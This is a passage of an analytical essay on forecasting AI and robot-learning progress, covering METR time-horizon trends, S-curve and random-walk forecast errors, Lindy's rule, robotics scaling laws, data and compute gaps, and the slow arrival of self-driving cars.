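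Ge and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on that single curve. It uses separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, and treats a model's ability as the product of the two. If the contributions of both technologies double every year, ability quadruples every year. When one levels off, ability only doubles each year, and when the other does too, ability stops growing. With a series of such technologies, growth can look roughly exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. The researchers' fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

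This is a reasonable account of how an exponential trend could end, but it assumes exactly two technologies. That assumption guarantees a plateau, and the data determine only its date. Past results can't show whether a third technology is about to arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

The test itself also changed in January 2026, when METR expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper.

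| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

The sets of models differ slightly between the two versions, but most of the difference comes from the tasks. So changing the test, without any new models, can alter the measured growth rate about as much as many real changes in progress would. That month, METR (2026) also published a note by a main author of the original study, who wrote that many people overstate the precision of the horizons. A later statistical study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), reanalyses METR's data with alternative models.

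Newer models soon passed the S-curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, already had, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, but it was not among the 15 models in the February paper. This result wasn't decisive on its own, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On the new tasks the horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR would hardly have needed this warning if the best horizons were still around three hours.

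That month the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, put the S-curve first in a "hall of fame" of trends that people had wrongly expected to flatten. He reproduced a chart on which the next model released was well above the curve. He argued that every exponential must end eventually, but that we can't tell from this whether it will end when somebody happens to analyse it. In his view, anyone who expects a particular trend to stop should explain what will stop it, or admit ignorance and use a general rule about how long trends last.

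Ge and colleagues don't seem to have answered him publicly. *Position*, the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still claims that the inflection point has passed, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. In their defence, they had said that continued exponential growth was also plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

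Alexander's criticism is convincing against the single S-curve. It is weaker against the two-technology model, because that model's forecasts stay close to METR's until July 2026. An exponential that doubled horizons every seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have reached only about five hours by May 2026. If the best horizon was really near 16 hours by then, both sides had underestimated progress. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would still fit, since at 16 hours it is less than 2% below an exponential.

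### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

Alexander ranks forecasts of solar power second and forecasts of birth rates third. The International Energy Agency predicted in successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* that yearly additions of solar power would level off or even shrink, but each time they kept growing. The United Nations similarly predicted for one country after another that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they continued to fall.

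Sandberg and colleagues also discuss forecasts of peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent world peak, but production had kept rising when the paper was written in 2021. Another of their examples is a July 2020 study's forecast that covid-19 infections would total about 14 million worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

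In most of these S-curve forecasts, the inflection point is close to the present, and the ceiling is often about twice the current level. If a robot sorts 80 parcels between failures today, the fitted ceiling will tend to be near 160. If it sorts 150 next year, a new fit will tend to give a ceiling near 300. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound if whatever slows growth strengthens at least in proportion to the level already reached. If the slowdown is strong early and increases little after that, the fitted ceiling may be too high.

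But a collection of famous mistakes doesn't show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong. Alexander chose his examples because they failed, and correct predictions of a plateau are less interesting to retell. He does mention one trend that leveled off. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for anything faster. To estimate the usual error, we would need forecasts chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

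### The error of an ordinary trend forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested thousands of such forecasts on historical data. They took yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. For each forecast, they extended the trend using only the costs up to a past year, then compared the result with what happened.

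Their model is a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where the drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Without shocks, the cost would fall exponentially. With them, a lucky year lowers the cost permanently, and the next year starts from there. This differs from fitting a straight line, which treats each year's deviation as temporary.

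To forecast $\tau$ years ahead from the last $m$ yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond take the average of those changes and extend it. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is also wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and the error is repeated in every year of the forecast, so it contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. In total, the variance of the error is

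$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The table shows the result for forecasts three years ahead.

| Past yearly changes, $m$ | Variance of the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12$K^2$ | 3.5$K$ |
| 2 | 7.5$K^2$ | 2.7$K$ |
| 5 | 4.8$K^2$ | 2.2$K$ |
| 10 | 3.9$K^2$ | 2.0$K$ |
| Unlimited | 3$K^2$ | 1.7$K$ |

Two results give one change, so $m = 1$ and the variance is about three times as large as with ten changes. A third result reduces the variance more than the next eight combined. No amount of past data can bring it below $3K^2$, because the future shocks haven't happened yet.

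Two results also give only one yearly change, which isn't enough to estimate $K$, the measure of how much those changes vary. Any estimate of $K$ requires at least two changes, and the average squared error, measured in units of that estimate, is finite only with at least four. With five changes, the uncertainty about $K$ still doubles that error. A forecaster with two results therefore has to take $K$ from comparable cases.

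Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to vary more, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. For solar panels, which became about 10% cheaper each year, $K$ was 0.15. For DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year, it was 0.83.

Suppose the cost of having a robot pick one item falls from 10 cents to 8 in a year. On the logarithmic scale this is an improvement of 0.22, so the pattern suggests a $K$ of about 0.19. If the cost keeps falling by 20% a year, it will reach 4.1 cents after three more years. With only one past change as data, the 95% interval for that forecast runs from 1.1 to 15 cents. With ten yearly changes of the same average size, it would run from 2.0 to 8.5 cents.

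The forecast is 4.1 cents whether costs have been falling for one year or ten. After one year, a complete stop at 8 cents would be an unremarkable error, and so would a rise above the original 10 cents. After ten years, a complete stop would be near the edge of what the forecaster should expect. Only the longer record makes a plateau surprising, which is probably the clearest difference between a trend and two results.

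When improvement is very fast, the formula gives a very wide range of forecasts. The official winning time in the robot 100 metres fell by 60% in a year, which corresponds to a $K$ of about 0.7. The constant-ratio forecast for 2027 was 3.5 seconds, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 25 seconds. Physical limits rule out far more of that range than the winning times do. The borrowed $K$ is also doubtful here because it comes from product costs, not sports results.

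When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with their 6,391 forecasts, errors grew with time much as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, seemingly because the shocks are correlated, so a good year tends to follow another good year. Using their preferred value for this correlation changes the variances in the example from 12$K^2$ to about 11$K^2$ for one past change, and from 3.9$K^2$ to about 6$K^2$ for ten. The longer record is still better, but by less than under the simple formula.

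In forecasts up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond found no statistically clear tendency for progress to be slower than predicted. That is some evidence against assuming that improvement usually levels off soon. However, they excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies, whose improvement over the whole record wasn't statistically clear. A technology that improved quickly for three years and then stagnated for twenty could easily have been excluded. Their results therefore probably understate the forecast errors to expect for a young robot technology, which might turn out to be like the 13 they excluded.

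Measuring progress against production instead of time wouldn't avoid the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law with forecasts from Wright's law, which uses cumulative production. In most cases the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How long do trends last?

The random walk gives a range of future costs but no date for the end of the trend. Lindy's rule, which Alexander recommends when nobody understands what drives a trend, gives a rough answer. A trend that has lasted for a time $T$ will end within a further time $t$ with probability

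$$\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

To derive it, suppose we come across the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The trend ends within $t$ if its total life is shorter than $T + t$, which means that more than $T/(T+t)$ of its life is already over. The probability of this is $1 - T/(T+t)$, or $t/(T+t)$.

Alexander dates rapid progress in AI from about 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%. He says such a trend will "on average" last as long again, but this is true only of the median. The mean is infinite because the rule gives a small probability to extremely long trends.

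For a robot trend, the answer depends heavily on its age.

| Age of the trend | Ends within 1 year | Ends within 3 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 3 years | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 7 years | 13% | 30% | 59% |

Under this rule, a one-year-old trend has an even chance of ending within the next year. The 95% interval for how much longer it will last is wide, from nine days to 39 years, because the rule uses so little information.

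Forecasters often can't tell which row applies. Two tests a year apart show only that a robot improved between them. If robots had already been improving at the same rate for two years before the first test, the trend is three years old, and the chance that it ends within a year falls from 50% to 25%. Forecasters also have to define what counts as the end of a trend. A logistic curve slows from the start on a logarithmic scale, so someone who counts any slowdown as the end would place the end at the start of the curve. A workable definition might be the first year in which the failure rate falls by less than a quarter.

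The assumption of a random moment is also questionable, because people tend to ask about a trend just after a spectacular result. If every such trend lasted exactly five years and people always asked after the first year, the rule would give a 50% chance of the trend ending within the next year, when the true chance would be zero. If spectacular results usually came at the end of a burst, the rule would underestimate the chance.

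Sandberg and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to the level of a logistic curve. The curve spends most of its time close to zero or close to its ceiling, so it is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment. They cautiously accept the reasoning for the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known.

Lindy's rule, under which older trends are more durable, also contradicts the usual picture of an S-curve, in which an older trend is closer to its ceiling and so more likely to slow soon. A historian of robotics could test which is closer to the truth by collecting 120 trends that had lasted one year, including the forgotten ones, and checking how long each one lasted. Under Lindy's rule, about 60 would reach the age of two, 40 the age of three, 30 the age of four and 24 the age of five. If most robot trends face similar ceilings, more would survive the early years,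 and the survivors would then end within a short period.

Until someone does this, 50% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a one-year-old trend will slow within a year, if nothing else is known about it. With robots, more is usually known. Part of the gain in the high jump came from removing the robots' hands, so the chance of a slowdown there within a year is probably well above 50%.

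## What keeps robot learning improving quickly?

A trend is easier to forecast if we know what drives it. Most of today's manipulation robots learn from examples, so their progress depends on how much data, computing power and testing their developers can get. Progress stays fast only if these inputs grow quickly and increasing them greatly reduces errors.

### From more data to fewer errors

A scaling law is a fitted rule for how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. The simplest form for data is a power law,

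$$\text{error} = aD^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, and $a$ and the exponent $\alpha$ are constants. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, that is about ten times as much.

If the data grow exponentially, $D = D_0e^{gt}$, then

$$\text{error} = aD_0^{-\alpha}e^{-\alpha gt}.$$

The error also falls exponentially, but at the rate $\alpha g$ instead of $g$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a laboratory that doubles its data every year halves its error only every 3.3 years. The table compares this laboratory with one that adds the same amount of data each year. Both start with 10,000 hours of data and a failure rate of 40%.

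| Year | Hours, doubling every year | Failure rate | Hours, adding 10,000 a year | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 40% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 32.5% | 20,000 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 26.4% | 30,000 | 28.8% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 21.4% | 40,000 | 26.4% |
| 5 | 320,000 | 14.1% | 60,000 | 23.4% |
| 10 | 10,240,000 | 5.0% | 110,000 | 19.5% |

After one year the two laboratories have identical results. They differ in how they will collect data from then on, which no test of the robot can measure.

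Some failures may not respond to more data at all, for example because the robot's camera can't see what its fingertips are doing. The formula then needs a floor, $E$:

$$\text{error} = aD^{-\alpha} + E.$$

Suppose 5 of the 40 percentage points are failures of this kind, and each tenfold increase in data halves the other 35. The failure rate then falls from 40% to 22.5%, 13.8%, 9.4% and 7.2%. A power law without a floor, fitted to the first two results, would continue to 12.7%, 7.1% and 4.0%. At a hundred times the original data, the two curves are only about one percentage point apart. A laboratory could therefore see an apparent power law while its robots' failure rate approaches a plateau at 5%.

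### What researchers have measured

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how robot policies improve as their training data covers more objects and places. They recorded people using hand-held grippers to pour water from a bottle and place a computer mouse on its pad. They then trained policies on data from one to 32 objects, places, or object-place pairs, and tested them with objects or places that were not in the training data. A tester scored each step of a task but did not choose which policy ran next. Over the whole project, the team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

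The gap between the robots' score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of objects or places. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reports exponents from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the gap took 2.3 to 4.7 times as many objects or places.

More demonstrations with the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair of object and place, or about 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. A laboratory that records all year in one kitchen might therefore report a plateau, while another that makes as many recordings but uses a new kitchen each day keeps improving.

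For two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed around 90% of the time in eight new places. But each power law was fitted to only six data points, and Lin and colleagues left out the floor because six points were too few to justify another parameter. They predicted that scoring 99% on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of objects and places, about 37 times as many as they had used, and left that prediction for others to test.

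Sartor and Thompson looked for the same pattern across 327 papers on robots and foundation models. Their fits cover 131 comparisons of success rates with different amounts of data. The average exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217, but exponents varied a lot with the kind of task. The next table shows what some of these exponents would mean. The failure rate in the last column starts at 30% because the median of the best success rates in their collection was 70%.

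| Exponent | $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to go from 30% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks (mean) | 0.155 | 88 times | 3.4 billion times |
| Sartor and Thompson, all comparisons (median) | 0.217 | 24 times | 6.4 million times |
| The example above | 0.3 | 10 times | 84,000 times |
| Sartor and Thompson, familiar tasks (mean) | 0.389 | 6 times | 6,300 times |
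| Lin and colleagues, lowest (objects or places) | 0.446 | 4.7 times | 2,100 times |
| Lin and colleagues, highest (objects or places) | 0.844 | 2.3 times | 56 times |

The typical comparison covered only a tenfold range of data, so the largest of these numbers aren't forecasts. But they are a reason to expect that collecting more of the same data won't be enough to reach 99% on unfamiliar tasks. Unless the method changes, progress will become very slow.

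The evidence for the power law is also weaker than it looks. On average the fitted curves matched the data much better than straight lines did, but many comparisons had only three data points, and the curves' three adjustable constants meant they could pass exactly through any three points that show diminishing returns. Sartor and Thompson also analysed only exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the cases. This excluded any comparison in which more data didn't help or in which gains were unusually rapid.

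The conclusion that robots benefit more from scaling than language models do comes from comparing robots' failure rates with language models' prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. These are different measures, and they need not fall at the same rate, even in a single system.

Newer work uses far more data but relies more on prediction error as a measure. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. It reports a scaling law for the difference between the model's predicted next action and the recorded one, after further training for a given set of tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video and reports a log-linear law, in which each doubling of the data lowers the prediction error by the same amount. The improvement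 didn't level off in the range tested, but it must eventually slow because the error can't fall below zero.

Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often failed to track a robot's real performance, so they used a tester's scores. In *EgoScale*, however, prediction error strongly predicted how well real robots did. The two findings are compatible because they come from different models and data, but anyone who reports only prediction error should show that it tracks performance on their own robot.

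| Work | Input | Largest amount | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Objects and places | 32 | Task scores on real robots |
| Sartor and Thompson | Demonstrations | 1 million | Success rates, real and simulated |
| GEN-0 | Recorded actions | 270,000 hours | Prediction error |
| *EgoScale* | Human video | Over 20,000 hours | Prediction error, which tracked real performance |

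In all four cases, the people who built the models also tested them. This includes the results Sartor and Thompson collected, which come from the original papers. Radical Ventures says Generalist's later model GEN-1.5 was still improving smoothly after eight months of training, but Radical is an investor in the company.

Gains credited to more data can also come from other changes. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports a dataset of half a million hours, less than twice the size of GEN-0's. According to The Robot Report, the company claims 99% success on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, which would be a 36-fold drop in failures. With any of the exponents in the table, doubling the data would cut failures by less than half. Most of the claimed gain would therefore have to come from other changes, and Generalist did redesign the model.

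### How long can the data keep growing?

The roboticist Ken Goldberg has estimated that robotics has a data gap of 100,000 years, or about 877 million hours. That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model.

Robot datasets are much smaller, though they are growing. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest research datasets around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, a collection from 21 institutions, then reached about 2,000 hours within months, and Scale AI later gathered more than 100,000 hours in under a year. Generalist's half a million hours, or 57 years, would have to grow about 1,750-fold to close Goldberg's gap.

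How long Generalist's dataset will take to reach 877 million hours depends on how it grows. It went from 270,000 to about 500,000 hours in the five months between the two models. If it keeps growing by the same factor, about 4.4 a year, it will get there in about five years. If it instead adds the same number of hours every five months, it will take nearly 1,600 years. We can't tell from two dataset sizes which is more likely.

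Robots may not need to close the data gap with language models. An hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and a robot can take much of its general knowledge from models already trained on text. Generalist AI goes further and says robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company may well have enough data to build useful products, but its own scaling law implies that data remain a limit, in the sense that more would still lower the error.

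Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, records exactly the movements the robot has to learn. But it is slow to expand, because each robot yields at most 24 hours of data a day and needs an operator for every hour, so collecting data twice as fast takes twice as many robots and operators.

Recording people directly makes it possible to collect training data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the "data hands" worn by Generalist's workers, pincers that record small movements and video during manual work. *EgoDex* (2025) combines video from the wearer's viewpoint with the position of every finger joint, which ordinary internet video lacks. In principle, such data could grow with the number of people who wear a device during their normal activities. But human hands differ from robot hands. Karl Pertsch,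 one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that human data are "not a silver bullet" and that fine control will still require a large amount of robot data. Even *EgoScale* needed some matched human and robot data after training on the video.

Simulated data can grow as fast as computing power, which makes it the easiest kind of training data to expand exponentially. But simulators still get friction and other details of contact wrong, so a robot can learn movements that work only in the simulator. More hours of the same simulation don't correct this, so the error on real robots may stop falling at a floor like the $E$ in the formula.

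Deployed robots could in theory sustain exponential growth in data on their own. If customers pay for robots that collect data as they work, and better robots attract more customers, data collection grows in proportion to its current level. Pertsch expects the cost of data to fall rapidly once this happens. However, the robots must first be good enough to sell, and a thousand robots that pack the same box in similar warehouses add many demonstrations but few new objects or places. Lin and colleagues found that more demonstrations help less than new objects and places. The most informative moments may also be the least frequent, as with rare cases in driving.

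### A catch-up in computing power

Robot models could also improve by using much more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest manipulation models used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models. The estimate is rough, since the upper end of Epoch's 90% interval for the manipulation trend is about five times the central value, which would raise the share to about 5%.

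Such a gap leaves room for a catch-up in which robot models grow faster than the largest models can. If compute for manipulation grows by a factor $r_m$ each year and compute for the largest models by a factor $r_f$, closing a 100-fold gap takes

$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(r_m/r_f)}\ \text{years}.$$

Epoch's trend lines imply growth of about 4.5-fold a year for manipulation between 2018 and 2025, and about fivefold for the largest models, so manipulation was not catching up. The table shows how long it would take to close the gap under different assumptions.

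| Yearly growth, manipulation models | Yearly growth, largest models | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 5-fold | never |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 6.6 years |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 3.3 years |
| 20-fold | 2-fold | 2 years |
| 4.5-fold | none | 3.1 years |

Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for compute is 0.141, though it comes from a single paper. With that exponent, increasing compute for robots 20-fold a year would cut errors by about 34% a year. After 3.3 years, robot models would catch up with the largest models in compute. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as that of the largest models, and errors would fall by 20% a year. Two tests during the catch-up would show the faster rate but wouldn't be enough to tell that it was temporary. Closing the gap would also reduce errors less than its size suggests, because at this exponent a 100-fold increase in compute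 cuts them only by about half.

Robot models may not yet be able to catch up with larger AI models in training compute. Many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI suspects that scarce data and hardware limits, rather than a lack of money or will, keep compute low. If those limits ease, the laboratories' unused computing capacity could allow a burst of progress.

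The size of the compute gap also depends on which training is counted. Epoch includes all the compute behind any model whose parameters affect the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. By that rule, a 2022 system that used Google's language model PaLM as a planner had no gap when it appeared, and neither does a robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra. The gap is still wide if only training specifically for robotics is counted. The largest amount of such training was about $10^{23}$ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest general model in Epoch's data.

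### Transfer, testing, hardware and money

Data are more useful when they help with more than one task. Suppose a laboratory has a million demonstrations, divided equally among 100 tasks. If nothing learned on one task helps with another, each task benefits from 10,000 demonstrations. With perfect transfer, each benefits from the whole million, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the error is a quarter as high. Better transfer can therefore produce a sudden improvement without new data, but these gains end once transfer is perfect.

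Some evidence suggests that learning transfers between robots. Pertsch describes a robot whose own training data included no Coke cans, but which could pick one up after it was also trained on data from other robots. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training. Such transfer is useful to a company that changes its hardware every year and wants to keep using its old data.

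Transfer between objects and tasks is less consistent. Galbot's warehouse robot needed about five minutes of training for each new item, according to Understanding AI. Generalist's chief executive said his company had basically solved new backgrounds, but he gave an example of what remains difficult, in which a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles.

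Progress also depends on how quickly researchers can find out what works. If Lin and colleagues' 15,000 attempts took two minutes each, including putting the objects back, the total was 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Testing also gets harder as robots improve, because the informative failures become rare. To observe 100 failures, a laboratory needs about 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 90%, 10,000 at 99% and 100,000 at 99.9%. At two minutes each, 100,000 attempts would take one robot almost five months of nonstop testing. Progress can therefore slow at high success rates just because researchers can't tell which of two versions is better. Simulators that rank models correctly would help a lot, even if they were too inaccurate for training.

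Hardware limits how quickly robots can improve. Several Agility Robotics robots fell over when they crouched but worked again once they stood up. The company's chief technology officer told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, and more training data would not have prevented it. Motors that overheat after a few minutes also limit data collection, since a robot that has to cool down half the time can record at most 12 hours a day.

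Someone also has to pay for exponential growth in data. If an hour of manipulation data costs $20 and a dataset of half a million hours grows 4.4-fold a year, collection would cost about $34 million in the first year and $13 billion in the fifth. Investors might pay that for robots that earn money, but they are unlikely to pay it for a slightly lower prediction error. Developers would therefore need a cheaper method or paying customers well before the fifth year.

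Some of the recent growth in research effort can't continue. Sartor and Thompson counted four publications on robot learning and foundation models in 2021. By December 2024 the total had reached 2,172, and 74% of those had appeared that year. If a rush of new researchers caused part of the field's recent progress, that part will shrink as the rush ends.

### Could general models cause a leap?

All of these estimates assume that robot models will keep improving as they do now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that this assumption could make forecasts too low. The full essay, ameliakmichael's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog*, starts by observing that better general models have so far done little for robots.

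Robots do already rely on models trained for other purposes. In Lin and colleagues' water-pouring task, a policy that started with a pretrained vision model scored 0.90 out of 1, and the same design without pretraining scored 0.03. But this gain is largely a one-off. Once a robot can recognise the bottle, an even better understanding of pictures may not help it pour. ameliakmichael notes that Physical Intelligence's π0 used a vision-language model with only 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix one with 7 billion, and argues that these small models weren't what held the robots back. (Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own data, so some developers may not even need the head start.)

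Robot learning would leap ahead if general models became good enough to do more than name objects. They might control robots directly, or plan the work and leave individual movements to a specialised model. They might also build far more realistic simulators, work out from existing videos which forces and movements a task requires, or invent better training methods. A laboratory could then make rapid progress without years of teleoperation, and a forecast of its progress based on past data collection would be too low.

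ameliakmichael admits that robots may simply need more real data than any general model can replace. Coding agents have become very useful in neighbouring fields without yet speeding up robotics dramatically, which the essay treats as possible evidence for this.

Results from autumn 2026 suggest a stronger link between general models and robots than the essay does. A language-model agent led RoboLab by a wide margin, and new releases of general models gained 20 to 28 points in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test within months. These are early signs of the direct route, but the gains are mostly in work that a model can plan and then delegate. Anthropic found that its newer models improved most consistently when they gave high-level commands, and much less so when they controlled movements directly. Project Fetch fits this pattern, since the programming was very quick but the robot still couldn't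 bring back the ball.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Many train robots on video of human hands, which shows where the fingers go but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

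Brooks argues that people had already done much of the design behind machine learning's success with speech, images and text, which is usually credited to researchers no longer designing the details by hand. Speech systems divide sound into the frequency bands that matter to human listeners, image systems keep neighbouring pixels together, and language models receive text already broken into meaningful pieces. Touch has no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying the signal, so nobody knows what to feed into the learning system.

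Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most policies turn the current sensor readings directly into the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he is confident that both objections will hold for at least ten years, but is less sure of a further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

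In terms of the scaling law, Brooks argues that the error floor, $E$, is high. If cameras don't capture the information a task requires, more video lowers $aD^{-\alpha}$ but not $E$. The absence of a plateau in *EgoScale* doesn't refute him, because a floor is hard to detect until the error gets close to it.

The stronger evidence against Brooks comes from Holson's first list. Holson, whose criticisms of robot data Brooks quotes with approval, had expected certain tasks to require touch, but Physical Intelligence's robot did them without it. Even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match. Perhaps vision is enough for many tasks if slow work is acceptable, though in a factory the lost time would be a serious drawback.

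Better sensors could also help robots keep improving. The RH20T dataset already combines video with force and touch readings across more than 110,000 robot recordings of tasks such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables. But according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and most robots still use two-fingered grippers much like those of the 1960s. Brooks knows the business well, though he isn't a neutral observer, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots in a market excited about humanoids.

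He predicts how good robots will be, not how fast they will improve. He accepts that deployed robots may become much more dexterous in the next ten years. If a gripper's failure rate halved every year, the number of attempts between failures would grow at an accelerating rate, but the gripper could still be very bad at lighting a match.

The hope for a leap and Brooks's objection conflict most directly over whether existing video can teach robots touch. A video of someone picking up an egg doesn't record how hard the fingers press. A sufficiently capable model might infer the force from how the skin flattens and from what it has learned about eggshells, which would make old videos usable as training data for touch. If it can't, people will have to measure the forces, and the data will grow only as fast as they can build and wear the sensors.

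## Why did self-driving cars slow down after a fast start?

Self-driving cars took much longer to arrive than their developers expected, even though the cars don't need a sense of touch and the developers have had billions of dollars and millions of miles of driving data. Their history also begins with two striking results 19 months apart, so it shows how well such a pair predicted later progress in this case.

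### From 7 miles to 132

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds American military research, offered $1 million to the winner of a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. According to DARPA, none of the 15 finalists finished. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*, DARPA's director remembers this as "quite an achievement" at the time.

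The second race took place in October 2005. According to DARPA (2014), 195 teams entered and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, the fastest in just under seven hours. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* says this surprised some veteran roboticists, who had expected the challenge to go unmet for years.

The best distance had grown 18-fold, or about 2.7 doublings a year. But the course ended at 132 miles, so nobody knows how much further the leading vehicles could have gone. The number of finishers gives a rough idea of how the whole field performed. If all 23 starters were equally likely to fail on any given mile, five finishers imply an average of about 86 miles before a failure. The same assumption for 2004, when the best of 15 vehicles managed 7.3 miles, gives an average of a little over two miles, so the improvement by this measure was nearly 40-fold.

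DARPA's desert races in 2004 and 2005 had no traffic. DARPA added it in the Urban Challenge of November 2007, held on a closed air base that served as a mock town. Six vehicles finished the course of about 60 miles. On a chart of the longest distance driven, 2007 would look like a step backwards from 2005, although the vehicles could now handle junctions and other cars.

### What executives promised

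By the middle of the next decade, many people in the industry thought they were close to a product. Understanding AI cites several of their forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project, 2015: his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | About 2020 | The project, by then called Waymo, opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 |
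| Ford, 2016: mass production of a car without a steering wheel | 2021 | No fully self-driving car was on sale even in 2026 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Human drivers still provided most rides |
| Zimmer, 2016: owning a car "will go the way of the DVD" | 2025 | Americans still drove about three trillion miles a year |

Urmson was describing his team's goal, so his missed prediction is the mildest of the four. Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He uses the list to illustrate hype, so it probably isn't a fair sample of all predictions, but it does show that the people closest to the technology could be badly wrong about it.

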